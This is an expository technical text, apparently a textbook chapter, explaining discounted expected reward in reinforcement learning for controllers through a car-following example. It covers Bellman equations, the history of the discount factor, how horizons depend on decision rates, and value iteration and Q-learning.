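# Discounted expected reward as the objective for learning controllers

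## How a control task becomes a sum of rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer finds a rule for acting by trial and error, using a numerical score to tell better behaviour from worse. Engineers use it to build controllers for robots, vehicles and other machines, partly because, as Santana (2025) points out in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, the mapping from sensor readings to motor commands is so hard to design by hand. The score is nearly always a sum of rewards, which are numbers the machine receives at every time step. The learning method adds up the rewards along a run, giving later ones less weight, and searches for the controller with the largest average sum. In safety-critical work, engineers usually also want a proof that the machine settles where it should and never enters certain states. To work out how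 far a large average sum goes towards such a proof, we need exact mathematical definitions of both the sum and the properties to be proved.

### A car behind another car

For example, a controller might work a car's accelerator and brake to keep it 30 metres behind the car ahead on a motorway. The *state* $s=(d,v)$ describes the situation at each moment with two numbers, the gap $d$ in metres and the relative speed $v$ in metres per second, which is the leading car's speed minus the follower's. The *action* $a$ is the follower's acceleration, which is negative when it brakes. A *controller*, called a *policy* in reinforcement learning and written $\pi$, is a rule that maps each state to an action.

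The *dynamics* describe how the state changes. With one decision per second, which is much too slow for a real car but convenient for arithmetic, a crude version is

$$d_{t+1}=d_t+v_t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+w_t-a_t,$$

where $w_t$ is the leading car's acceleration. The follower does not choose $w_t$ and cannot predict it exactly, so the model treats it as random. Car and controller form a *closed loop*: the action changes the gap, the new gap becomes the controller's next input, and so on. A controller that looks sensible at each single moment can still produce a bad loop, for instance by correcting so hard that the car lurches back and forth around the 30-metre mark.

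Last comes the *reward*. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, describes a mobile robot that docks at a station, with nearly the same mathematics as the car, and rewards it with minus a weighted sum of squares. The same recipe gives the car

$$r(s_t,a_t)=-\big[(d_t-30)^2+v_t^2+a_t^2\big].$$

The reward is zero when the gap is exactly right, the speeds match and the pedals are at rest, and negative otherwise. The three squares have equal weight. A designer who cares more about comfort than about precision would give $a_t^2$ a larger weight, but the theory does not determine how large it should be.

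A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$, a reward function $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that sets the weight of later rewards. It usually also includes a distribution $\rho_0$ over starting states. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history must carry no further information about what comes next. The lecture notes *Markov Decision Problems* trace this idea to classical mechanics, where an object's motion can be predicted from positions and momenta together, without knowledge of its past.

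For the car, the gap alone would fail this test, because a steady 30-metre gap and a 30-metre gap that is closing at 10 metres per second lead to very different futures. Even the pair $(d,v)$ fails if a driver who has started to brake tends to keep braking, because then the leading car's previous acceleration helps predict its next one and belongs in the state too. Designers often try to fix this by giving the controller a short history of sensor readings, but Lee warns that this supplies context without guaranteeing the Markov property. Most of the theorems assume that the property holds, which is easy to forget when reading them.

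### The objective

The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by $\gamma$ once for every step of delay. The objective is the expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $\gamma^t$ is the weight on the reward at that step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible runs. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35, and the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is ten steps.

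Suppose the leading car holds its speed, the follower starts at the same speed but 40 metres back, and the controller is $a=0.2\,(d-30)+0.8\,v$. In the first second the follower accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and the controller receives a reward of $-(10^2+0^2+2^2)=-104$. The next rewards are about $-104.2$, $-69.9$, $-36.0$ and $-15.0$, and after six seconds the gap is within a metre of the target. With $\gamma=0.9$ the return is about $-294$. A controller that never accelerates or brakes keeps the gap at 40 metres and receives $-100$ every second, so its return is a geometric series that sums to $-100/(1-0.9)=-1000$. By this measure the active controller is better, which matches common sense.

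Real traffic doesn't hold its speed, so the same controller produces many different runs. The expectation averages over the starting state, the randomness in the dynamics (here, the other driver), and the controller's own randomness if it has any, as learning controllers often do during training in order to explore. To get the probability density of a whole run, Lee starts with the density of the first state under $\rho_0$, then multiplies by two factors for each step: how likely the controller is to pick that action in that state, and how likely the dynamics are to lead from there to the next state.

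Only the action factors depend on the controller, so changing the controller can raise $J$ only by shifting probability from runs with low returns to runs with high ones. Each run's return is weighted by its probability, so a terrible run that happens once in ten thousand drives gets one ten-thousandth of the weight. The probabilities are those in the training environment, typically a simulator, which may not resemble the road. Lee lists failure under conditions far from those in training as a key limitation of learned policies.

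Searching for a controller means fixing a family of candidates and looking for the member with the largest $J$. For the car, the family could be all rules of the form $a=k_1(d-30)+k_2v$. The search is then over pairs $(k_1,\,k_2)$, and $(0.2,\,0.8)$ is one candidate. In deep reinforcement learning, the family is a neural network with thousands or millions of adjustable parameters, and $J$ is a function of those parameters. Even a perfect search guarantees only that no other member of the family has a higher $J$ than the controller it finds, and practical algorithms only approximate this result.

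### The value function and the Bellman equation

It helps to ask for the expected return from each state separately. The *value function* of a controller is

$$v^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],$$

and $J(\pi)$ is simply the average of $v^\pi$ over the starting states. Santana takes care to separate two quantities that beginners run together: the return is what one particular run actually collects, while the value is a prediction, averaged over every run that could follow from that state. In the example with steady traffic there is only one possible run, so the two coincide at $-294$.

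Because a run consists of one step followed by a shorter-by-one run of the same kind, values at neighbouring states are linked. This link is the *Bellman equation*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$v^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma\,v^{\pi}(s')\big].$$

The value of a state is the expected reward now plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. In the car example, the follower is still 40 metres back after the first second but is now 2 metres per second faster than the leader. The value of that state is about $-211.5$, so the value of the starting state is $-104+0.9\times(-211.5)$, or about $-294$, as before.

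The equation above evaluates a controller that somebody has already chosen. For the best achievable value $v^*$ there is a version with a maximum in it:

$$v^{*}(s)=\max_{a}\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v^{*}(s')\big]\Big).$$

The reasoning behind it, which Bellman named the principle of optimality, is that the tail of a best plan must itself be a best plan; otherwise one could swap in a better tail and improve the whole. The practical gain is large. Anyone who knows $v^*$ no longer has to compare entire controllers, because in each state it is enough to pick the action that attains the maximum. When rewards are bounded and $\gamma<1$, exactly one bounded function satisfies the equation, by a contraction argument. (The car's squared error is not bounded if the gap can grow without limit, so strictly the argument needs a cap on the gap or on the reward.)

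With finitely many states and actions, a controller built this way is best from every starting state, so the choice of $\rho_0$ affects its score but not its actions. A neural network of limited size may not be able to represent that controller. If it can't, the search has to accept worse results from some starting states to get better results from others. The choice of $\rho_0$ then affects which controller scores highest, because a small gain from common starts can outweigh a large loss from rare ones.

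### The same problem written as a cost

Control engineers had been solving problems of this kind long before anyone spoke of deep reinforcement learning, and they write them with the sign reversed. Set the cost $c(s,a)=-r(s,a)$. Maximising the expected return is then the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the Bellman equation keeps its shape, with $\min$ where $\max$ stood. For the car, $c=(d-30)^2+v^2+a^2$. The two vocabularies translate term by term, much as Lee lays them out:

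| Reinforcement learning | Optimal control |
|---|---|
| state $s$, action $a$ | state $x$, control input $u$ |
| controller (policy) $\pi$ | feedback law |
| reward $r$ | minus the stage cost |
| return | minus the accumulated cost |
| value function | minus the cost-to-go |

The translation is exact, but the two fields usually treat the discount factor differently. Optimal control often omits it ($\gamma=1$) and keeps the sum finite by other means, such as a fixed end time or a controller that drives the cost to zero quickly enough. Reinforcement learning nearly always keeps $\gamma$ below one. A stability theorem from the control literature therefore may not apply to a controller optimized for a discounted sum, even though the formulas look almost the same.

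### Where the objective came from

The discounted sum did not originate in the control of vehicles. One early source is game theory. Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*, studied two players who move through a set of states and collect payoffs from each other. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley required every step to carry some chance of ending play. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, spells out the consequence: if the chance of stopping is at least $s$ at every step and no single payoff exceeds $M$ in size, the expected total is at most

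$$M+(1-s)M+(1-s)^2M+\dots=\frac{M}{s}.$$

The survival probability $1-s$ takes the place of $\gamma$ in the return, so one can read a discount factor of 0.99 as a one-in-a-hundred chance, at each step, that the run stops and rewards end. Without an opponent, the game becomes a decision problem for one controller. A later paper, *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, notes that even a game that never ends reduces to a Markov decision process when one player is a dummy.

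Around the same time, Bellman was developing dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem by working through its one-step pieces. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) describes a physical system whose state variables change as decisions are made at certain times, which is already close to the modern picture. The model got its name three years later from *A Markovian decision process* (Bellman, 1957), which analysed a recurrence that had come up in a problem about when to replace industrial equipment.

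Ronald Howard developed policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a controller and improving it, while working as a doctoral student on how the retailer Sears should mail its catalogues. Howard (2002) recalled that he had not known of Bellman's ideas when he wrote his thesis in 1957, though his adviser may have. His book followed in 1960. Blackwell (1962), in *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, credited Howard with solving the discounted problem and then studied the harder case with no discount, treating it as the limit of discounted problems as the factor approaches one. Blackwell's reward is an income, and a unit of income $n$ days in the future is worth the discount factor to the power $n$.

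All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known. Christopher Watkins's 1989 doctoral thesis introduced Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, without a model. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, first published in 1998, then made the expected discounted return the field's standard objective. Recent introductions such as Santana's still use its definitions.

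Historically, the justification for the discount factor came from games that might stop and from money that is worth more today than next month. Both are good reasons to discount in those settings, but they are unrelated to whether a car keeps its distance.

### What a proof would have to say

A *specification* is a precise statement of required behaviour that a controller either meets or violates. For the car it might read: from every covered starting state, and for every way the leading car may brake within its physical limits, the gap stays above zero for ever. In symbols,

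$$\text{for all } s_0\in S_0,\ \text{all } w\in W,\ \text{all } t\ge 0:\quad d_t>0,$$

where $S_0$ is the set of covered starts and $W$ the set of possible acceleration histories of the leading car.

Choosing $S_0$ takes some thought because no controller can avoid a crash from every start. A follower that closes at 20 metres per second on a car travelling at steady speed, and that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, needs $20^2/(2\times8)=25$ metres to match speeds. If the gap is 5 metres when the controller takes over, a crash is already certain. A sensible specification excludes that start, although the objective $J$ still assigns it a score.

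A *correctness guarantee* is a proof, under stated assumptions, that the closed loop meets its specification, either in all covered cases or with a stated probability. The assumptions include how accurate the dynamics model is, how wrong the radar can be and how hard the other driver can brake. The proof applies only where they hold, so a proof for a car with dry tyres doesn't cover the same car on ice. A probabilistic guarantee, such as "the chance of a collision within one hour is below one in a million", still limits the probability of a specific event, which a high average score does not do by itself.

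A single counterexample refutes the claim "No covered start leads to a collision", but the average score can be high even if some runs go badly, provided they are rare enough. Suppose controller A scores $-100$ in 999 runs out of a thousand and crashes in the remaining one, for a return of $-5000$. Its average is $-104.9$. Controller B hangs back a little, never crashes, and scores $-120$ every time. The objective ranks A above B, even though A violates the specification and B meets it, assuming those thousand runs are all that can happen. A designer could reverse this ranking by lowering the return from a crash to $-50{,}000$, which drops A's average to $-149.9$. But the search still returns only the best candidate it found, which may crash, either because every member of the family does or because the penalty is too small for crashes that are rarer still.

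Proximal policy optimization (PPO), one of the most widely used algorithms for training robot controllers, improves the expected return step by step. Lee's textbook on robot learning states that PPO alone does not guarantee that every action or trajectory is safe.

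## What the discount factor does to the sum

Changing the discount factor $\gamma$ can change which controller scores highest, even when the car, the traffic and the reward stay the same. It also affects whether an endless sum is finite, how long an exact algorithm takes to compute that sum, and how many seconds of the future noticeably influence the controller. Engineers usually pick a single $\gamma$ for all of this, and a choice that helps in one respect often hurts in another.

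### A finite total

The geometric series that bounds the total payoff in Shapley's games also bounds the return. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, then

$$\Big|\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big|\le\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

*Discounted cost* (LaValle, 2020) derives the same bound for costs. With rewards between $-1$ and $1$, the return is between $-10$ and $10$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and between $-100$ and $100$ at $\gamma=0.99$.

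Without discounting, the sum can fail to rank controllers. A car that stays 10 metres off target forever gets a reward of $-100$ each second, and one that stays 1 metre off gets $-1$. Both undiscounted totals are minus infinity, even though the second car is better. With $\gamma=0.9$, the returns are $-1000$ and $-10$. A task with a fixed end doesn't have this problem, and Lee notes that it may use $\gamma=1$. *Crazyflow* (2026), which describes a drone simulator, uses $\gamma=1$ in one of its training methods, which trains on stretches of 40 steps.

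The bound also shows why returns at different discount factors aren't comparable. The car that stays 10 metres off scores $-1000$ at $\gamma=0.9$ and $-10{,}000$ at $\gamma=0.99$ for identical driving. Multiplying the return by $1-\gamma$ removes the difference, because the weights $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$ add up to one and the result is a weighted average of the rewards, which is $-100$ in both cases. *Action-Aligned Latent Planning for Versatile Humanoid Loco-Manipulation* (Lin, Shi and Liu, 2026) rescales returns this way to train one humanoid controller with two discount factors at once.

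A finite return is weak evidence about what the machine does in the long run. If an error starts at 1 and grows by 2% per step, the squared error grows by about 4% per step without limit. At $\gamma=0.9$, the weights shrink faster than the squared error grows, so the discounted squared errors add up to only about 15.7.

### Contraction, and what patience costs

The previous section stated that the Bellman equation for the best controller has exactly one bounded solution. The proof takes a few lines. Write the right-hand side of the equation as an operator $T$, which turns one guess $v$ at the value function into another:

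$$(Tv)(s)=\max_a\Big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(s')\big]\Big).$$

Take any two bounded guesses $v$ and $w$, and let $D$ be the largest difference between them at any state. For a fixed state and action, the reward is the same under both guesses and cancels. What remains is $\gamma$ times the average difference between $v$ and $w$ over the possible next states, and an average can't exceed the largest difference, so the scores of each action differ by at most $\gamma D$. If no action's score differs by more than $\gamma D$, the best scores can't differ by more than that either. Hence

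$$\max_s\big|(Tv)(s)-(Tw)(s)\big|\le\gamma D.$$

An operator that shrinks every distance by a fixed factor below one is a *contraction*. By the contraction mapping theorem, it leaves exactly one function unchanged, here $v^*$, and repeated applications converge to $v^*$ from any starting guess. This procedure is called *value iteration*. One application across all states is a sweep, and after $k$ sweeps the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error.

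To cut the error a thousandfold, $\gamma^k$ has to fall to 1/1000, which takes 66 sweeps at $\gamma=0.9$, 688 at $\gamma=0.99$ and 6905 at $\gamma=0.999$, or roughly seven times the effective horizon in each case. These counts come from an upper bound, so an easy problem may need fewer sweeps, but some problems need that many. For example, for a machine with a single state and a reward of 1 per step, starting from a guess of zero, the error after $k$ sweeps is exactly $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$.

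That formula also shows that the thousandfold figure understates how many more sweeps a long horizon needs, because the starting error grows with the horizon too. Getting this one-state machine's value right to within 0.01 takes 66 sweeps at $\gamma=0.9$ but 917 at $\gamma=0.99$. It is also easy to stop too early, because when the latest sweep changes no value by more than $\delta$, the remaining error can still be as large as $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 times $\delta$ at $\gamma=0.99$. LaValle notes that a small factor makes value iteration converge much faster but may produce a poor, short-sighted plan.

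At $\gamma=1$ the proof shows only that two guesses never move further apart, which doesn't guarantee convergence. Other properties of the problem can sometimes guarantee it. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni, 2026) proves that an algorithm with no discount factor converges to a unique solution, at a speed that depends on how the system moves between its states. Its proof uses a different measure of distance and assumes that the system can get from every state to every other without falling into a fixed cycle.

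The contraction proof also assumes that the computer applies $T$ exactly. Lee warns that approximating the value function or the search for the best action can change whether and how the iteration converges. A neural network that represents the value function for a humanoid robot is such an approximation, so the theorem doesn't directly cover it. Where the theorem does apply, it guarantees that the computed values approach the best achievable values, but not that the best controller keeps the robot upright.

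### From steps to seconds

The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is the sum of all the weights $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$, so the discounted rewards have the same total weight as that many undiscounted ones. Holme, Rabault and colleagues (2026), in *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine*, call it a common rule of thumb, by which a controller with $\gamma=0.99$ takes about 100 future steps into account. Later rewards still count, since the first 100 carry about 63% of the total weight and it takes about 300 to reach 95%.

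With $\gamma=0.99$, the horizon is about 100 steps, or two seconds for a robot that makes 50 decisions a second. If its engineers double the decision rate and leave $\gamma$ unchanged, the horizon drops to one second and the objective becomes more short-sighted, probably unintentionally. To keep the horizon at two seconds, two new steps must discount as much as one old step did, which requires $\gamma=\sqrt{0.99}\approx0.995$. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) applies this correction in its experiments "to prevent unfair shortsightedness".

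The general rule is

$$\gamma=e^{-\Delta t/\tau},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between decisions and $\tau$ is a time constant in seconds. After $t$ seconds the controller has made $t/\Delta t$ decisions, so the weight on a reward at that moment is $\gamma^{t/\Delta t}=e^{-t/\tau}$, and the decision rate has dropped out. For short steps, $\tau$ is almost exactly the effective horizon in seconds. The number can look strange when someone states it per second. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a discount factor of 0.25 per second, which at 40 milliseconds per decision is an unremarkable 0.95 per step, with a time constant of about 0.7 seconds.

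*Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a paper on rewards for robotic manipulation, derives exponential discounting from the single requirement that an extra delay must cut a reward's weight by the same proportion however much time has already passed. If $D(t)$ is the weight at delay $t$, this means $D(t+s)=D(t)D(s)$, and the only continuous solutions with weights between zero and one are exponentials, including the constant weight of no discounting. The weight $1/(1+t)$ does not meet this requirement, because one second of extra delay halves the weight of an immediate reward but takes only about 9% off a reward that is already nine seconds away. A controller that plans with such weights can later abandon its own plan merely because time has passed. The Bellman equation also requires exponential weights, since it treats the rest of a run as a new run with the same relative weights.

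Engineers often use the simpler formula $\gamma=1-\Delta t/\tau$. *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* (2025), a paper on legged locomotion, uses it with $\tau=2$ seconds, so $\gamma$ falls from 0.975 at 20 decisions a second to 0.83 at 3. The two formulas nearly agree when steps are short compared with $\tau$, but differ more as steps get longer.

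Holme and colleagues used the simple formula well outside the range where it is accurate. They simulated a rotating detonation engine, in which combustion waves race around a ring-shaped chamber, and trained controllers to change the number of waves by adjusting the fuel injection pressure. When the controllers adjusted separate segments of the ring, the time between decisions, $\Delta t$, ranged from 0.25 to 8 of the model's time units, each about 49 microseconds on a laboratory engine. Setting $\gamma=1-\Delta t/10$ to hold the horizon at 10 units gave better training than using one fixed $\gamma$ for all rates. But the formula gives $\gamma=0.975$ at the fastest rate and 0.2 at the slowest, so a reward 16 units away has a weight of about 0.20 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. The exponential rule would have given about 0.20 in both. The formula therefore discounted distant rewards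 more heavily for the slowest controllers than for the fastest, whereas a single fixed $\gamma$ would have discounted them less heavily.

Keeping the horizon fixed in seconds has its own drawback. The detonation controller makes 40 decisions within its horizon at the fastest rate, but barely more than one at the slowest. Holme and colleagues point out that the more decisions come before a reward, the harder it is for the learning algorithm to determine which of them contributed to it.

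The rewards need adjusting as well. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) multiplies each step's reward by the length of the step, because otherwise a controller that decides twice as often collects twice as many rewards per second. Doubling every reward would leave the ranking of controllers unchanged, but one-off rewards don't double. Suppose the car is penalized 100 per decision for a poor gap and 50,000 once for a crash. At one decision a second and before discounting, the crash penalty equals 500 seconds of poor following. At ten decisions a second it equals 50 seconds, so the higher decision rate makes a crash count a tenth as much relative to poor following.

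Some controllers choose how long to hold each action. For these, *Dynamic Decision Frequency with Continuous Options* (2022) discounts exponentially with the action's actual duration, so the factor varies from one decision to the next. With a fixed factor per decision, the controller could reduce the discount on a distant reward just by deciding less often.

Converting published settings into time shows how widely the horizons differ:

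| Controller | Decisions per second | $\gamma$ | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot, shorter horizon (Lin and colleagues) | 50 | 0.8 | 0.1 s |
| Humanoid robot, longer horizon (Lin and colleagues) | 50 | 0.98 | 1 s |
| Detonation engine, same pressure all round (Holme and colleagues) | about 2000 | 0.9 | about 0.005 s |
| One-legged robot, fastest rate (*Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions*) | 20 | 0.975 | 2 s |
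| One-legged robot, slowest rate (same work) | 3 | 0.83 | 2 s |

The humanoid and the slow one-legged robot have similar discount factors, 0.8 and 0.83, but their horizons in seconds differ by a factor of 20. The popular value 0.99, which *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) lists for its racing drones, also doesn't determine a horizon in seconds without a decision rate. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), a neural network controls the magnetic field of a fusion device 4000 times a second, so $\gamma=0.99$ would give a horizon of 25 milliseconds. The plasma-rotation task in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) has steps of 20 milliseconds, so the same $\gamma$ would give a horizon of two seconds.

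Lin and colleagues used two horizons because their humanoid needs both precise reactions to contact and movements that stay coherent over longer periods. They compared this with a single fixed discount factor by having each version reproduce skills that separate expert controllers had already learned. In simulated tasks where the robot first approached the object, using two horizons raised the success rate from 75.4% to 81.9% for picking up a box and from 61.8% to 83.5% for opening a door, but lowered it from 69.3% to 52.9% for grasping an object. These results suggest that the best horizon depends on the task, even for one robot running at one rate.

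A discount factor may be chosen to suit the learning algorithm rather than to express how much the future matters. For the same 10-second drone flight, *Crazyflow* lists $\gamma=1$ for a method that differentiates through the simulator and $\gamma=0.92$, a horizon of 12.5 steps, for PPO. The flight is identical, so the difference presumably reflects what each algorithm needs to train well.

### A chance that the run ends

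As in Shapley's games, one can read $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the run ends after each step. If that chance is the same in every state and for every action, a run reaches step $t$ with probability $\gamma^t$, so the expected total of undiscounted rewards is $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\big]$, which is exactly the discounted objective. The average run lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, the same as the effective horizon.

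Discounting describes a real task when something outside the controller's influence can end the run, with the same probability at every step. A warehouse robot that staff call away to other jobs at random moments nearly meets this condition. A robot with a draining battery doesn't, because its chance of stopping rises with time. A car that might crash doesn't either, because the chance of a crash depends on how the controller drives.

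For most physical machines, a constant chance of surviving each step is only a convenient assumption. The trials in *Variable-Impedance Muscle Coordination under Slow-Rate Control Frequencies and Limited Observation Conditions* last up to 20 seconds and end early if the robot falls. With a time constant of two seconds, this assumption would give a run less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting the full 20 seconds, which is far too low for a robot that has learned to walk.

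Algorithms usually handle real endings separately. The version of Q-learning in *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* trains its value estimate towards

$$r+(1-d)\,\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'),$$

where $Q(s',a')$ is the estimated value of action $a'$ in the next state, and $d$ is 1 if the run has really ended and 0 otherwise. A fall sets $d=1$ and removes all later rewards, while $\gamma$ applies at every step regardless. Keeping the two apart matters because the controller can learn to avoid falls, whereas it can do nothing about $\gamma$.

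When every reward is negative, as for the car, ending a run early raises the score. The follower that stays 40 metres back scores $-1000$ at $\gamma=0.9$, while a run that ends after one second scores $-100$. Unless the designer adds a separate penalty for crashing, a crash can score higher than a long drive at the wrong distance.

With a two-second time constant, a collision one minute from now has a weight of about $10^{-13}$, which under the survival reading means that the drive would almost certainly be over by then. But the car's specification requires a positive gap at every time $t\ge0$, so a collision after a minute violates it just as much as a collision now.

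### Which controller wins

Suppose a robot can stay where it is and earn 1 per step, or walk $n$ steps unpaid to a place where it earns 2 per step for ever. Staying has a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Walking delays every payment by $n$ steps and has a return of $2\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. The walk wins only if

$$2\gamma^n>1,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma>2^{-1/n}.$$

The threshold is 0.933 for $n=10$ and 0.993 for $n=100$, which correspond to effective horizons of about 15 and 145 steps. So the robot needs an effective horizon about 1.44 times as long as the walk.

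Suppose a controller can stay where it is and earn 1 per step, or walk for $n$ steps without reward and then earn 2 per step. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $n=100$, the discounted sum is 100 for staying and about 73 for walking, so the best controller stays. Over 10,000 steps it collects an undiscounted total of 10,000, while walking would have collected 19,800. More training data or a better algorithm wouldn't help, because staying is optimal for the stated objective. No value of $\gamma$ below one suits every task, since a longer walk always needs a larger $\gamma$ to be the better choice. But in any one problem with finitely many states and actions, some controller remains best for every $\gamma$ below one that is close enough to one.

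Experimental results match the direction of this effect. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with clustered rewards. Larger discount factors performed better as the number of rewards per cluster was reduced from 20 to 2, especially when the rewards were more widely scattered. Adamczyk and colleagues reject the discounted objective for exploration, where the aim is to visit all states evenly, because the horizon artificially limits how far away a state can be and still matter.

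For a safety-critical controller, the unrewarded walk may be the effort of avoiding an accident. Take the follower from the previous section, which closes on the leading car at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. Suppose the gap is just over 25 metres, so the car must brake fully now to avoid a crash. The controller makes 50 decisions a second, and its only rewards are a penalty at each decision equal to the square of its acceleration and a penalty of 50,000 for a crash. Full braking incurs a penalty of 64 per decision for 2.5 seconds. If the car doesn't brake, it crashes after 1.25 seconds.

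At $\gamma=0.99$, the discounted penalty is about 4600 for braking and about 27,000 for the crash, so the best controller brakes. At $\gamma=0.8$, the penalty for braking is about 320, but the crash is about 62 steps away and its discounted penalty is less than 0.1, so the best controller does not brake. By the time the crash is close enough for its penalty to affect the decision, no controller can prevent it. In other systems, a low $\gamma$ can make it optimal never to bring the machine to its target.

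## How algorithms search for a controller that maximises the sum

Value iteration computes the optimal values from a known model of the machine. Q-learning estimates them by trial and error, and policy gradient methods adjust the controller directly. All three use the discount factor γ, but the usual code for the policy gradient methods that train most robot controllers omits it in one place where the mathematics requires it.

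### Value iteration with a known model

Take again the robot that can stay where it is for 1 per step or walk unpaid to a place that pays 2. Here the walk takes two steps, from A through B to C, and $\gamma=0.9$. Value iteration starts from zero everywhere, and each sweep scores an action by its reward plus 0.9 times the next state's value from the sweep before:

| Sweep | Stay at A | Leave A | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
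|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 1.62 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 5.42 |
| 4 | 3.44 | 3.08 | 3.44 | 4.88 | 6.88 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.39 | 6.19 | 8.19 |
| Limit | 15.58 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 18 | 20 |

The reward at C takes one sweep to affect the value of B and another to affect the value of A. Staying at A still scores higher than walking to C until the fifth sweep, so an engineer who stops after four sweeps and picks the higher-scoring action gets a robot that never leaves A. With $\gamma=0.7$, staying scores higher after any number of sweeps, because the two-step walk scores higher only if $\gamma$ exceeds $2^{-1/2}\approx0.707$.

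The method needs the transition probabilities and a list of all states. A grid with 100 values for the car's gap and 100 for its relative speed has 10,000 states, which is easy to handle. A humanoid with 30 joint angles and 30 joint speeds would need $100^{60}$ states on the same kind of grid, so any practical method has to approximate.

### From value errors to control losses

Suppose an approximate value function $\hat v$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value $v^*$ at every state, and the controller $\pi$ picks the action that looks best according to $\hat v$. Let $a^*$ be the truly best action in state $s$ and $a$ the one that $\pi$ picks. Since $a$ looked at least as good,

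$$r(s,a^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\hat v(s')\mid a^*]\;\le\; r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\hat v(s')\mid a].$$

Replacing $\hat v$ by $v^*$ changes each side by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, so the chosen action is worse than the best one by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$, if the controller behaves perfectly afterwards. It doesn't, because it can make the same kind of mistake at every later step. If $L$ is the largest loss from any state, then $L\le2\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma L$, and so

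$$\max_s\big[v^*(s)-v^{\pi}(s)\big]\le\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

This is $18\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.9$, $198\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.99$ and $1998\varepsilon$ at $\gamma=0.999$. For the car, a loss of 198 at $\gamma=0.99$ equals an extra penalty of 1.98 every second forever, which the car incurs by staying about 1.4 metres off its target gap. So a value function whose error is at most 1 everywhere could still produce a controller that never closes the last 1.4 metres.

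No smaller bound holds in general, as an example with two states shows. In state A, a machine can move to a resting state for a reward of zero or stay for a reward of $-2\gamma\varepsilon$ per step. Both states have a true value of zero. If $\hat v$ is too high by $\varepsilon$ at A and too low by $\varepsilon$ at the resting state, the two actions look equally good. A controller that breaks the tie by staying will stay forever and lose exactly $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

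The bound is often very pessimistic. Errors that favour the wrong action at every step are presumably rare, and an error that raises all values equally does no harm, because it leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The bound is also hard to apply in practice, because $\varepsilon$ is the largest error over all states, and engineers can usually measure errors only in states that the machine has visited.

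### Q-learning from samples

Q-learning does without the transition probabilities. It stores an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate, towards a target made from the observed reward and next state:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big].$$

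Suppose the car is 40 metres back at matched speed, accelerates at 2 metres per second squared and receives the reward of $-104$. Its current estimate for that choice is $-320$. In the next state, the estimates for three possible accelerations are $-230$, $-210$ and $-260$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the target is

$$-104+0.9\times(-210)=-293,$$

which is 27 above the current estimate. With $\alpha=0.1$, the new estimate is $-320+0.1\times27=-317.3$.

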